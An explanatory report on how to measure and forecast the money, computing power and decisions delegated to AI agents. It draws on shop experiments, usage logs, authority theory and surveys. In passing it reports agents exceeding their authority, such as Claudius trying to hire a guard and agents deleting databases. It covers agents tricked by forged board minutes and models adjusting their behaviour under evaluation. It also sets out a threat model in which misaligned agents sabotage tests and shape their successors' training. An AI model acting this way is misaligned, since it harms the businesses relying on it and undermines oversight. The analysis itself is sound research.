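# Measuring and forecasting the money and decisions delegated to AI agents

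## What is handed to AI agents, and why anyone would count it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. It can produce text like a plain chatbot, but it can also run code, edit files, send messages or pay for things. Developers build most of today's agents on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and private users now give agents work that used to need a person at every step. They also give agents budgets, passwords, processor time and the right to settle some questions without asking, but nobody knows the overall scale of this delegation.

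Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on scoring agents by inspecting their code, describes agents as AI systems that can achieve complex goals autonomously. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the tool-based definition instead. That definition suits counting better because it is easier to check whether a system has a payment tool than to agree on whether a goal is complex.

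An office might let an agent keep its supply cupboard full on $300 a month. The agent reads the stock list, sees that printer paper is low, looks up prices at several suppliers, places an order and pays. Each use of an outside function is a tool call, so this errand takes perhaps half a dozen. Only the order and the payment change anything outside the agent.

Offices have automated reordering for years without AI agents. Amazon Business describes a replenishment service in which software reorders an item on a schedule or when stock falls to a set level. The customer makes the buying decision once, at the start. An agent that handles the reordering makes that decision again each month, and it might change supplier, buy double because of a discount, or decide that the office needs a better stapler.

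Anthropic ran something close to this in its San Francisco office in 2025, together with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Anthropic gave the agent, nicknamed Claudius, a web search tool, a way to keep notes, a chat channel to customers and an email tool for contacting wholesalers, a role Andon Labs played. Claudius decided what to stock and when to reorder, and it set the checkout prices. In the instructions Anthropic published, the designers set an opening balance, warned the agent that it would go bankrupt below $0, and asked it not to order far more than the machine and storeroom could hold. The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

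### Money, computing power and decisions

Money is the easiest of the three to see. In late 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claudius in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal and gave it $1,000 to start. At first a person approved its purchases; later, Futurism reported, it could place orders of up to $80 on its own. At Andon Labs' San Francisco boutique in 2026, an agent named Luna had a budget of $100,000 and a company credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*.

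People can delegate decisions and money separately. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the office shop in which Anthropic gave Claudius better tools but no means of payment. Claudius still researched suppliers and set prices, but it had to check with a person before each purchase. The replenishment software, by contrast, commits money every month without making any new decisions.

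Computing power matters a great deal inside the companies that develop AI, where agents write code and run experiments on expensive processors. A shop agent, by comparison, needs only enough to run itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with the authority to choose research projects, which could spend its employer's computing power on improving its own hacking skills. An agent with spare computing power could also start more agents. Decisions and computing power overlap as categories, because a decision to approve a large training run also commits a great deal of processor time.

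Decisions can't be meaningfully added up the way dollars or processor-hours can. Bloomberg Government's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna, the AI agent running a boutique, chose what to sell and at what price. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also interviewed applicants and hired two full-time staff. A bare tally of decisions is hard to trust because it would count pricing a tote bag the same as hiring a person.

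### Limits and payments, permission and use

Spending limits and standing access to a bank account or customer database are stocks, meaning they exist at a given moment whether or not anyone uses them. Payments, decisions and processor-hours per day are flows. Knowing one kind of quantity tells you little about the other. If the newsroom agent's $80 limit applied to each order, with no daily cap, the agent could place twelve $80 orders in a morning and use up $960 of its $1,000, or place none for a week.

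Whether the stock or the flow matters more depends on the concern. The stock is the amount that could be lost suddenly. The flow better indicates how far a business has come to depend on agents.

An agent may not use all the permission it is given. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires its user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. If a programmer turns approval off and then asks only for one corrected comment, the agent uses almost none of the permission it has. The same difference affects data about tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tracked how often people downloaded tools for agents but could not measure whether any agent then called them.

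An agent can also use more authority than it was given. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire a staff member as its security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and backed off when a colleague pointed this out.

Authority can shift even when no settings change. At the Wall Street Journal, a second agent acting as chief executive was supposed to supervise Claudius, the agent running a vending machine. Joanna Stern recounted in a Journal article, carried by To Vima, that a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's approval powers. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything in the machine became free. The agents still formally ran the shop, but a customer effectively controlled the prices. Economists describe this as a gap between formal and real authority.

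Permissions are usually stated as stocks and use as flows, though there are exceptions, such as a daily spending cap, which is a permission stated as a flow.

| | Permission granted | Permission used |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Balance, card limit, largest order allowed without approval | Payments made per day and their total value |
| Computing power | Processor quota, right to start jobs | Processor-hours consumed per day |
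| Decisions | Matters the agent may settle alone | Choices per day that took effect without a person judging them first |

### Why delegation matters if an AI is misaligned

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and according to Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the leading companies have no clear training method that reliably produces the intended goals.

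Passing standard tests is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Models are getting better at recognising evaluations and adjusting their behaviour to them. Standard tests also recently failed to distinguish production models, which may be aligned, from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

One common worry about such a system is that it would try to acquire money, computers or influence. Anthropic wrote in its account of the office shop that more autonomous AIs may in the longer term "have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". But an agent that has been given a company card, the password to a live database and the authority to approve other agents' work already has what it would otherwise have to steal. Misuse of that access would probably also be harder to catch than a break-in, which leaves signs that security staff know to look for, because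 a payment within the card's limit is recorded alongside all the legitimate ones.

Pistillo and colleagues make this argument about AI companies in particular. They compare a misaligned agent with employee-like permissions to a malicious insider. Such an agent could influence the training of its successors so that they share its goals, and it could sabotage the tests that would expose them. They see a significant chance that a leading company will eventually hand its research process to a misaligned agent without knowing it. They give no probability and are arguing for disclosure rules, so this is best read as a judgement, although the mechanism they describe does not depend on the exact probability.

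Stein's distinction between an agent's inclination to misbehave and its ability to do damage helps with measurement. The inclination depends on the underlying language model, and the ability depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only read and analyse might deceive its user, but it cannot itself transfer the user's savings. Tools also determine what damage an agent can do by mistake. Agents have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do because they had tools for irreversible actions.

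The basic reason to count what is handed to AI agents is to estimate exposure, meaning the harm that would be possible if the agents now trusted turned out to be misaligned. Nobody can yet measure alignment with much confidence, but somebody has to set the card limit, the permissions and the processor quota, and that usually leaves a record that can be counted. There is a case for making the estimate early, because agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

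The counts have limits. Stein points out that a wide range of possible actions is not itself a harm. Agents also sometimes act beyond their permissions. Pistillo and colleagues cite attempts by misaligned agents to hack government websites and outside companies, which a tally of permissions would not have included.

### Who else wants the numbers

People with no interest in misalignment want much the same figures. Economists, for example, want to know which work is moving to agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) separates four things that earlier research tended to conflate: what AI could do, what usable products offer, what workers use, and what they have committed to AI by building it into a routine.

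Most existing measures do not cover that last layer. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models to rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks. It estimates that 35.2% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable to agents, and 2.5% is fully delegable. These figures measure what could be delegated, so a clerk's whole job could count as delegable even if the clerk still does all of it.

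Lee and colleagues try to measure the commitment itself using about 888,000 public "skill files", which are written instructions that prepare an agent for a particular task. A skill file is better evidence than a rating of what AI might be able to do, because someone took the trouble to write it. But some people publish these files to demonstrate what agents can do, and a file does not show how often, if ever, an agent runs it. The index built from these files compares occupations with one another but does not give a total.

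Financial regulators have their own reason to track what is delegated to agents: many agents run on the same few models, so one fault could make them all act alike. Stein discusses possible "agent bank runs", in which agents withdraw money simultaneously, but describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far. Even so, the UK's financial authorities took part in a trial that monitored the tools agents can use to make transactions.

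For a firm, the more mundane question is what an agent could commit it to. Within days, the newsroom agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. In Anthropic's office, Claudius and its supervising agent were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Neither case involved hidden goals. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which left them doing business like a friend who wants to be nice.

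### What official statistics leave out

Official statistics count how many businesses and workers use AI, but none records how much money, computing power or decision-making people have delegated to AI agents. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that around 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from around 12% in September 2023. In the US, the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reported that about 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. A worker who asks a chatbot to polish an email and one who lets an agent handle purchasing both count as users.

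The Census Bureau also surveys businesses, and it designed the latest AI supplement to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* to capture AI use across a broad range of business functions. The supplement also includes questions about training, workflow changes and technology investments, according to Grundy, Breaux and Khatiwoda (2026) in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The closest official wording to delegation is probably an answer option in the *Proposed Supplement Questions* for an earlier round, where a business could report using AI to automate and replace operations or tasks. That option doesn't specify whether a person still approves the result.

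Data on spending are even scarcer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, reliable data remain limited, particularly on what businesses spend on AI products. Even perfect data on those purchases would not show how much money AI itself spends.

The evidence that does exist is partial, and a good deal of it comes from companies that sell agents:

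- Usage logs are AI companies' records of what agents do with their models, down to the single tool call.
- Tool registries are public collections where developers publish tools for agents, usually with download counts.
- Web traffic data come from companies that handle requests to websites and try to identify which ones an agent made.
- Payment records from card networks, payment firms and public blockchains capture some of the transactions that agents start.
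- Company disclosures cover agents at work inside the AI companies, which publish them voluntarily, sporadically and each on its own measures, as Pistillo and colleagues complain.
- Surveys and interviews, such as those behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) and the 12-country study of small firms in Portugal Global's *Empowering SMEs in the Age of AI*, can reach arrangements that leave no trace in anyone's logs, though the small-firm sample was not a representative one.

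## Deciding what counts as a delegated decision

Usage logs, payment records and surveys count different things. Measuring the share of decisions made by AI agents requires defining what one decision is, which decisions to include in the total, how much weight to give each one, and when a decision counts as made by the AI. These choices can change the measured share for a single office from under 10% to over 90%.

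Given a list of decisions, the AI's share is:

share = Σ (wᵢ × aᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is how much decision i matters, and aᵢ is the degree to which the AI made it, from 0 when a person decided alone to 1 when the AI did. If every weight is 1, the formula gives a plain count.

Suppose an office makes 1,000 purchasing decisions in a year: 900 of $50, 90 of $1,000 and 10 of $100,000. An AI agent makes all the $50 decisions and 45 of the $1,000 decisions with nobody checking, and staff make the rest. The agent has made 94.5% of the decisions, but they account for only $90,000 of the $1,135,000 the office spent, or 7.9%.

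Both figures are correct. The 94.5% is a fair guide to how much routine work staff would have to take back if the agent broke down, and the 7.9% is a better guide to how much of the budget the agent controlled.

Suppose the agent also drafts a proposal for each of the ten largest orders, and a manager approves nine of them unchanged. Counting those nine as the agent's decisions raises its share by count only slightly, to 95.4%, but raises its share by value much more, to 87.2%. The value figure therefore depends almost entirely on whether the manager made the decisions or just signed off on them, which a purchase ledger doesn't record.

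### Units and denominators

An agent might make six tool calls to restock printer paper, but this is one task and one transaction. Counting tool calls would record six acts, when the agent made perhaps two choices that anyone would care about, the supplier and the quantity. Counts of small units are also easy to inflate. An agent that splits one $960 order into twelve $80 orders makes twelve transactions without deciding anything more. Weighting transactions by value prevents this inflation, because the twelve orders still add up to $960.

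Large units, by contrast, understate how much people delegate. Anthropic's research on Claude Code found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. If each project counts as one decision, people made all the decisions, even though the agent probably made most of the choices within each project, such as how to store the data.

The denominator, the total number of decisions made by people and agents, causes at least as much trouble. Agents log nearly everything they do, but a clerk who glances at the shelf and decides that the paper will last another week leaves no record. A total built from logs therefore misses many human decisions and overstates the AI's share. Other published figures avoid this problem by counting only what agents do. Anthropic's human-involvement figures, for example, are shares of tool calls, so they can't show how much of an organisation's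 decision-making has moved to agents.

Agents also make decisions that nobody used to make. If the office's agent starts checking prices every day and makes 1,000 extra small choices a year about whether to switch supplier, its share of decisions by count rises from 94.5% to about 97%, although the staff decide as much as before. This is one reason to be careful with forecasts like Gartner's that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. A firm could reach 15% by handing existing decisions to agents or by adding many new ones.

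The count also needs a rule for older software. Treating each repeat order from an automatic replenishment service as a new AI decision would make it appear that offices had delegated many decisions to AI years before AI agents existed.

### Weights

Money is the obvious weight for purchases, but many consequential decisions have no price. Deleting a customer database costs nothing to carry out, so it would add nothing to a count weighted by dollars. A hiring decision could be weighted by salary, but that leaves out most of what matters about the choice.

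When estimating exposure, it is probably better to weight decisions by the cost of undoing them than by the amount spent. A $100,000 furniture order that the office can return within 30 days could then weigh less than a $5,000 deposit that it can't get back. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) draws on OpenAI guidance that ties an agent's risk to its write access, the reversibility of its actions, its permissions and the amount of money involved. Two people building weights from those factors would probably build different ones. It therefore makes sense to publish the unweighted count next to any weighted share, so that readers can see how much the weights change the result.

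A share is also sensitive to errors about heavily weighted decisions. In the purchasing example, ten orders account for 88% of the value, so an error about a handful of their approvals changes the share more than errors about hundreds of small orders.

### Formal and real authority

The term aᵢ is the hardest part of the formula, and economists had a theory for it long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of which are so bad that picking a project blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss learns how good the projects are with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder.

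A boss who has learned about the projects picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate has learned about them, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because she knows their interests at least partly overlap. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the boss learns about the projects and e is the probability that the subordinate does, even though the boss has the formal right to decide every time.

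The subordinate can be an AI agent. If a manager signs every decision but studies only one proposal in five closely enough to form a view, and the agent has worked out a proposal in 95% of cases, the agent effectively settles 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the decisions.

The boss in this model approves proposals she hasn't studied because her time is limited and blocking them all would be worse for her. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are common when a person supervises fast software. But her approval makes sense only if the subordinate's interests are close enough to hers. If the subordinate is a misaligned AI, that condition can fail without the boss knowing, and she would keep approving its proposals.

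An agent can influence a decision by choosing the options as well as by recommending one. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. In the purchasing example, staff decided the other 45 middle-sized orders themselves, but if they chose from a shortlist that the agent had drawn up, aᵢ for those orders is not quite 0 either.

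Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also argues that the company that trained the model holds part of this authority. He gave several models 20 business decisions with two options each, then changed the circumstances to see whether their recommendations would change. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was substantially less able to shift its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to. The leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. If many offices approve proposals from the same model, thousands of seemingly separate decisions may partly reflect one set of defaults.

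Formal authority is easy to write down. Arora and colleagues propose that developers sort an agent's possible actions into three tiers, using the example of an agent that coordinates hospital discharges. The agent may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists without asking. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order. A statistician could learn from such a document which decisions are formally the agent's, but not how carefully the clinician reads the drafts. Arora and colleagues cite research which found that human oversight is often designed into a system but absent in use.

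### Scales of automation

Engineers have tried to use scales to describe the cases between "the person decided" and "the machine decided". The best known comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000). The paper splits a job into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. It uses a ten-level scale for the choosing and doing. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

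The interesting part for counting is the middle of the scale:

- At level 4 the computer suggests one option.
- At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
- At level 7 it acts and then has to inform the person.

If a delegated decision is one that takes effect without a person judging it first, every decision at level 7 or above qualifies. A level 6 decision qualifies when the time allowed for review runs out before anyone has looked at it. A level 5 decision requires a person's approval, so it never formally qualifies, but in practice it does if the person approves it without reading it.

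Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang built a scale specifically for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences when asked, while the agent takes the lead. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something consequential. An observer watches and can switch the agent off.

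In the purchasing example, the staff are observers for the $50 orders and the manager is an approver for the $100,000 orders. The same agent handles both, so giving it a single autonomy label would be misleading. The label should apply to each decision, or at least to each type of decision. Likewise, the six-step AL0 to AL5 scale for AI research work is more informative when applied to each kind of task than to a whole company.

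These levels are ranks and have no natural numerical values. Converting level 5 of 10 into aᵢ = 0.5 assumes that every step up the scale hands over an equal amount of control, which nobody has shown. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) also object that discrete levels rely on subjective judgement and can't track changes in an agent over time. They propose a continuous score for each task, based on how much the user delegates to the agent, consults with it and collaborates with it.

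In a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another, the score was only weakly linked to costs. Companies further up the chain did better when their agents were more autonomous, while those nearer the customer did worse. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent does its job well.

Trumpler and colleagues' score has a different limit when used to count decisions. They distinguish authority (which decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice), but neither is quite the same as influence over the result. An agent that consults its manager about every order would presumably get a low autonomy score, even if the manager always said yes.

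*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered tasks from travel booking to personal finance. In open answers, respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. The paper concludes that delegation is a mixture of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. A single number between 0 and 1 can't show how these are combined, so the arrangement people seem to prefer is also one of the hardest to score.

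### The legal test

Some rights in European law depend on whether a machine made a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the formula, these decisions would have a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. An agent's rejection of a job applicant could therefore count in full, but the office's paper orders would not count.

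Taken literally, the word "solely" would let any organisation escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". EU data protection authorities ruled out the simplest version of this in their guidelines on the article, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

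The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know how the company had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

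This is close to a test of real authority, since the Court considered what settled the outcome, not just who formally made the decision. It is less useful for statistics, because the Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and nobody can examine every approval in an economy the way a judge can examine one bank's use of one score.

### Evidence on rubber-stamping

The 87.2% in the purchasing example is calculated as if every approval were a rubber stamp. It is therefore an upper bound on what the nine approvals can contribute, because a manager who approves a proposal may agree with it. She might have studied the same suppliers and placed the same order without the agent. The record of her approval would not show whether she agreed with the proposal or rubber-stamped it.

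A randomised trial gives some idea of how often the agent changes the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as evidence that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe asking 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the participants had to say whether to extend or end a fictional advisory programme for farms.

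Along the way, the participants faced four choices of method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity and whether to include farms that had not enrolled. Each choice had two defensible options, and a separate coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference. The agent had to argue honestly, without misrepresenting the data, and change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

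The participants went with the agent's side 86% of the time on the four choices of method. Since a coin had picked that side, people who ignored the agent would still have matched it 50% of the time. The more useful figure is the effect of the agent's lean on the probability of choosing a given option, which was 72 percentage points. Roughly speaking, the agent's lean settled about 72 choices in every 100, and the other 28 would have gone the same way whatever it had argued. (This assumes that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent.)

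Some participants had expressed a preference before the agent argued its case. Mediafax reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

Asking participants afterwards would have revealed little of this. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A survey that asks managers whether they or their AI agents make the decisions will probably understate the agents' role, even if every manager answers sincerely.

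There are good reasons not to read 86% as a general rate of rubber-stamping. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that the researchers had set up the agents to push in one direction, and that following a sound argument does not necessarily mean giving up one's judgement. Both options were reasonable, so deferring to the agents did little harm and may even have helped. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 participants made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of 11 analysts who worked without AI. That comparison is weak because the 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average.

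The agent's lean also had much less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured a different course. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points in their main analysis (p = 0.069), so chance could plausibly explain it. Their test of whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate also gave an uncertain result.

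However, the agent may have influenced the final recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, how it leaned on the four choices of method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Counting only the final recommendation could therefore mean recording a human decision when the agent had already shaped the numbers behind it.

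These effects can stand in for aᵢ in the purchasing example, but only as an illustration. A manager considering a $100,000 order is in a different position from an analyst choosing a statistical method, and the true value of aᵢ for her could be almost anything.

| Value of aᵢ for the nine approved proposals | AI share by count | AI share by value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the manager decided) | 94.5% | 7.9% |
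| 0.17 (trial's effect on the final recommendation) | 94.7% | 21.4% |
| 0.72 (trial's effect on choices of method) | 95.1% | 65.0% |
| 1 (every approval was a rubber stamp) | 95.4% | 87.2% |

The trial could not show whether people catch bad advice, because neither option was wrong. Experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, described by TecnoAndroid, tested this directly by giving 3,132 people difficult questions along with deliberately false AI suggestions. Participants could always say that they didn't know, but they did so far less often when they saw a suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Because the suggestions were false, genuine agreement can't explain the result, though the participants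 were not experts approving work in their own field.

Evidence from real workplaces is thinner. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They argue that the volume and speed of agents' output push reviewers to either rubber-stamp the work or hand the review to more agents. Researchers could measure how carefully reviewers check by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and recording how many of the flawed ones reviewers reject. This would come closer to measuring aᵢ than counting approvals does, because careful reviewers should reject more of the flawed proposals than careless reviewers do.

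### A working official definition

The closest thing to an official count comes from UK finance. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, surveyed banks, insurers and other firms and received 118 responses. The firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24%, or about 13% of all use cases, were semi-autonomous, meaning that they could make a range of decisions alone but were designed to have humans oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all use cases had fully autonomous decision-making.

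That 2% is a share of AI use cases, not the share of decisions that AI makes. A fraud model that screens every card payment counts once, and so does a tool that a lawyer opens once a month. The denominator contains only uses of AI, so it leaves out everything that people decide without it. The classification reflects how firms say they designed their systems, which is closer to formal authority than to real authority. Some firms may not know who holds real authority, since 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

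The survey did include something like a weight, a rating of each use case's materiality based on factors such as the money involved, the number of customers and the importance to the business. Firms rated 62% of their use cases as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. But the published results don't show how many of the fully autonomous uses were high in materiality. With weights of 1 for low, 10 for medium and 100 for high, the fully autonomous 2% of use cases would make up 0.1% of the weighted total if they were all low in materiality, and 10.6% if they were all high.

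The figures also cover mostly older technology. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most common type of model, at 32% of use cases. Foundation models, which include the language models behind today's agents, accounted for 17%.

No later edition has appeared. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on the 2024 findings and notes that the Bank and the Authority are working on an update. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the 2026 survey is open and now explicitly covers agentic AI, with results expected by the end of the year. If the new edition still counts use cases, a bank could give an agent ten times as many decisions without changing its count.

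## What usage logs show about the autonomy people grant

Usage logs let AI companies see how people supervise agents without asking them. Anthropic's February 2026 study used logs from two sources. Claude Code provided whole sessions, from the user's first request to the last edit. The public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products, covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 API tool calls and examined each one separately, along with the instructions and conversation that came before it.

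To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's researchers had Claude do most of the reading and label the records, and they checked its labels against internal data where they could. Elapsed time can be measured without such labels, but identifying whether a human was involved takes judgement, so Anthropic relied on its own model to assess how independently its own agents worked.

### How long agents run

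A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

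Anthropic suggests that the fall may have come from a change in the mix of sessions, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The measure is fragile because many newcomers with small requests would lower the 99.9th percentile even if existing users changed nothing.

Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy because a faster model finishes the same job sooner, as does an agent that splits the work among several helpers. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output were all the agent did, that mode would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without the user taking back any control.

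Waiting has the opposite effect. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines records from Claude Code with data on the code that teams produced, puts the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes for data running to April 2026. Its clock includes idle time. When the analysts looked at a small sample of the longest runs, they found an agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that woke every ten minutes to check on something and produced nothing. (Jellyfish's median of one minute doesn't contradict Anthropic's 45 seconds, since its formula adds a minute to every turn and can't give a lower value.)

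Jellyfish also reports that the user was active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of the shortest nine-tenths of turns. Much of that difference probably comes from how Jellyfish defines a turn. It ends a turn when the user types something, so a turn can only become long while the user isn't typing.

### Approving and interrupting

Permission settings are closer to what people mean by autonomy. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

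That is plausible, though the figures allow other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The sample also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, so the curve may partly reflect differences between people rather than changes in any one person. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns.

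The agent's behavior also affects the result. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. A model that asked fewer questions would make more of the decisions even if no user changed a setting.

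Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users approve prompts without checking them, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate also covers only actions that still triggered a prompt. A more informative figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they give plans more thought than individual actions. Anthropic gave these figures while explaining why it was replacing the prompts, so it had some reason to make manual approval look weak.

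The replacement, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. An automated classifier checks each tool call, blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and allows the rest. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

This makes it hard to extend the February figures. Before August, a session without manual approvals usually meant that a user had changed a setting. Now it may only mean that the user left the settings alone, so the share of such sessions should jump whether or not users trust agents more. Auto mode also doesn't fit a simple division between actions that a person checks and actions that nothing checks. The action is reviewed before it takes effect, but not by a person, so the choice still counts as delegated.

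### Who makes the choices in a session

Approval data show who could have stopped an action, but not who chose it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) directly examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, attributed each one to the user or the agent, and classified it as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

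Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions on average. Their overall share also depends on how many decisions of each kind a session contains. A user with these average shares would make 30% of the decisions in a session with three planning decisions and twelve execution decisions, but 45% in a session with equal numbers of each.

The study also found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

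The agent took 12 actions per prompt for people whom the model rated as experts in the task, compared with five for novices. More actions don't necessarily mean more delegated decisions, because the user may have already decided what the agent should do. For example, an accountant who spells out twelve reconciliation rules may have decided on all twelve actions that the agent then takes. The rating also depended partly on how precisely users framed their directions, and precise directions are easier to carry out in one go.

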